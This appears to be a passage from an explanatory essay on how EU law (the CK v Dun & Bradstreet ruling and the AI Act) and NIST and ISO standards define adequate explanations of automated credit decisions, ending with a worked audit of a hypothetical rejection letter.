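The ruling is close to Merry and colleagues' 2021 definition of a good explanation. The words "actually applied" require accuracy, so a letter that gives low income as the reason when the model used a postcode would fail, even if it was convincing. The explanation must also suit its audience and serve its purpose of letting the person give her view of the decision and contest it. But the Court did not say how to measure accuracy or understanding, or how much of either is enough.

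The ruling also doesn't require the model to be explainable. A lender using a neural network could try to comply by reporting how changes to an applicant's data alter the result. But if the lender can't find an explanation that is both true and intelligible to the applicant, it can't use the network's complexity as an excuse. The duty to explain decisions therefore puts some pressure on lenders to choose models they can explain.

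The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation is true. It feared that companies could otherwise give false explanations, which would make the right worthless. The Court of Justice replied that another part of Article 15 already lets her check her personal data. It added that if the firm's actual assessment differed from the one it had reported to her, the firm would have to explain how it reached the actual one. The Court did not require every explanation to come with a way to verify it.

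### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell CK anything more. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business or trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

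An official may therefore be able to inspect a formula that the applicant never sees. The GDPR separately lets data protection authorities demand any information they need for their work. With the formula and CK's data, an authority could recalculate her score and compare the result with what the firm told her. The judgment prevents a company from using trade secrecy to avoid all scrutiny, though it does not require that test.

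### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes a system's provider, usually its developer, from its deployer, the organisation that uses it. The two relevant articles both concern "high-risk" systems, some of which are listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes systems for credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, in its 2024 wording, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions. This comes closer than the GDPR to requiring an explainable system. However, it requires only that the deployer, such as a lender, can interpret the output, so a system could comply and still leave loan applicants unable to understand its decisions.

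Under *Article 86* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a person can ask a deployer for an explanation if it used a high-risk system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article covers nearly all the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

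Unlike the GDPR provision, Article 86 doesn't require the computer to have decided alone. If a loan officer rejects someone after reading a model's score, the lender may have to explain how she used the score and why she refused the loan. The lender could perhaps do that without explaining how the model calculated the score, since the article mentions the system's role but not its logic.

The dates are complicated because the EU amended the Act in July 2026. These are the dates that follow from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

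| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 13, for Annex III systems such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026, with the complication below |

The amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but did not change Article 86 or the date it takes effect. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether a rejected applicant can use it before December 2027. After that, the Act will still exempt most systems already in use until their design changes significantly. A private lender that introduces its model before then could therefore avoid Articles 13 and 86 for years. For regulated products, the European Commission may also limit Article 13 where other EU law gives equal protection.

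Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. A system that conforms to an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, the only such standard published by then for high-risk AI covered providers' quality management. There was still no harmonised test of whether a system is transparent enough for Article 13.

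### NIST's four principles

The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published principles for systems that their developers intend, or a law requires, to be explainable. They are not legally binding. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set them out:

- *Explanation:* the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
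- *Meaningful:* the intended audience understands the explanation.
- *Explanation accuracy:* the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- *Knowledge limits:* the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so even a false or unreadable explanation satisfies it. The next two require an explanation to be accurate and understandable, and the report reviews ways to measure both. Tests of understanding include asking people to predict a model's output, timing them on a task and collecting their ratings. Tests of accuracy include deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks as most important and randomising a network's layers. The report doesn't recommend any particular measure or set a minimum score, and it warns that measures of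 accuracy "may not be universal or absolute".

"Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" offers no measures for its fourth principle, knowledge limits, because Phillips and colleagues found little work on evaluating them. In their example, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird.

Unlike the other three, NIST's fourth principle concerns when a system should answer at all. The lender's four-input formula takes income in thousands of pounds. If a clerk enters 30,000 instead of 30, the applicant's score rises from 18 to 23,994 and the lender approves her. Anyone who knows the formula can explain that score exactly, but a system that accepted an income of 30,000 would violate the fourth principle. A model can therefore be explainable without meeting all four NIST principles.

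The international specification ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 also covers the explainability of machine-learning models. According to its published scope, it describes methods that serve the aims of different groups, such as policymakers and end users, and gives guidance on when each method applies. The scope does not mention a pass mark.

### Auditing one rejection letter

Suppose the lender operates in the EU and uses the four-input formula to reject the applicant who scored 18 when she needed 30. The lender's letter to her lists the two inputs with the highest attribution scores: "The factors that counted most against you were your missed payment and your debt repayments." An auditor wants to know whether this explanation is adequate.

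| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Did the lender send reasons in plain language? | The letter |
| Were the data about her correct? | Her application and credit records |
| Does the letter describe the decision the lender actually made? | A record of the inputs, the score and the version of the model |
| Did these two inputs count most against her? | The model, the attribution method and the profile it compared her with |
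| What would have got her approved? | The ability to run the model |
| Can applicants use the letter? | A test with applicants |

The applicant can use the letter and her records to find some mistakes, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone else, but she can't use them to confirm that the ranking is right. With the formula, the auditor can confirm the ranking when the applicant is compared with the average past applicant, but a comparison with zero values would put debt first. The lender doesn't say in the letter which comparison it used, so the applicant can't know what the ranking means.

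The auditor can also calculate which single changes would have raised the score to 30:

- no missed payments
- repayments of 16% of income instead of 40%
- an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000
- nine years in the job instead of three.

None of this is in the letter. An applicant who read it might reasonably cut her repayments to 30% of her income, the average among past applicants, and apply again. She would score 23 and the lender would reject her a second time. If the model were a neural network, the auditor could still find such changes by running it repeatedly, without seeing its weights.

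Access to the model can't show whether applicants understand the letter. If the lender asked a sample of them which change would get them approved, they would probably do badly, because the letter gives no amounts.

The list alone would probably not satisfy the GDPR either. It names two of the four inputs but doesn't explain how the lender used them, so it is about as uninformative as telling CK that her data had equal weight. Adding "With no missed payments, you would have been approved" would bring it much closer to what the Court suggested might be sufficient.

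### Flexible or fixed standards

The Vienna court's concerns are the best argument against a flexible standard. If the law doesn't fix what a company must disclose, the company can choose information that nobody can check. Companies also can't know in advance whether their explanations are good enough, and people may have to go to court to find out. CK won her case in Austria in October 2019, but the Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025, and it left the Vienna court to decide what explanation would be enough in her case.

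Phillips and colleagues defend flexibility because audiences differ. A neuroscientist explains a finding differently to a colleague than to an undergraduate. A tornado warning has to be short enough for people to act on at once, so it leaves out why forecasters issued it. The expert's list in CK's case shows the problem with fixed content, since it would have given her a formula she might not have been able to use.

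A strict standard could also demand more of machines than of people. A loan officer's sincere account of why she rejected someone might fail a faithfulness test too. Phillips and colleagues reviewed research on human explanations and concluded that people's accounts of their own decisions are largely unreliable. They report that experts disagree about whether machines should just match people or do much better.

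Flexibility makes more sense for the letter to the applicant than for the evidence behind it. The expert's list would be useful in an audit file, even though it would make a poor letter. A regulator could let lenders choose their own wording while requiring them to record the inputs and the model version, check every stated reason by running the model, and test the letter on applicants. When it matters how the model works as a whole, the regulator could also ask for the checked account of every part that Merry and colleagues proposed in 2025. It would still have to decide how many applicants must understand the letter and how much error to allow, and neither the Court nor NIST has set a figure for either.
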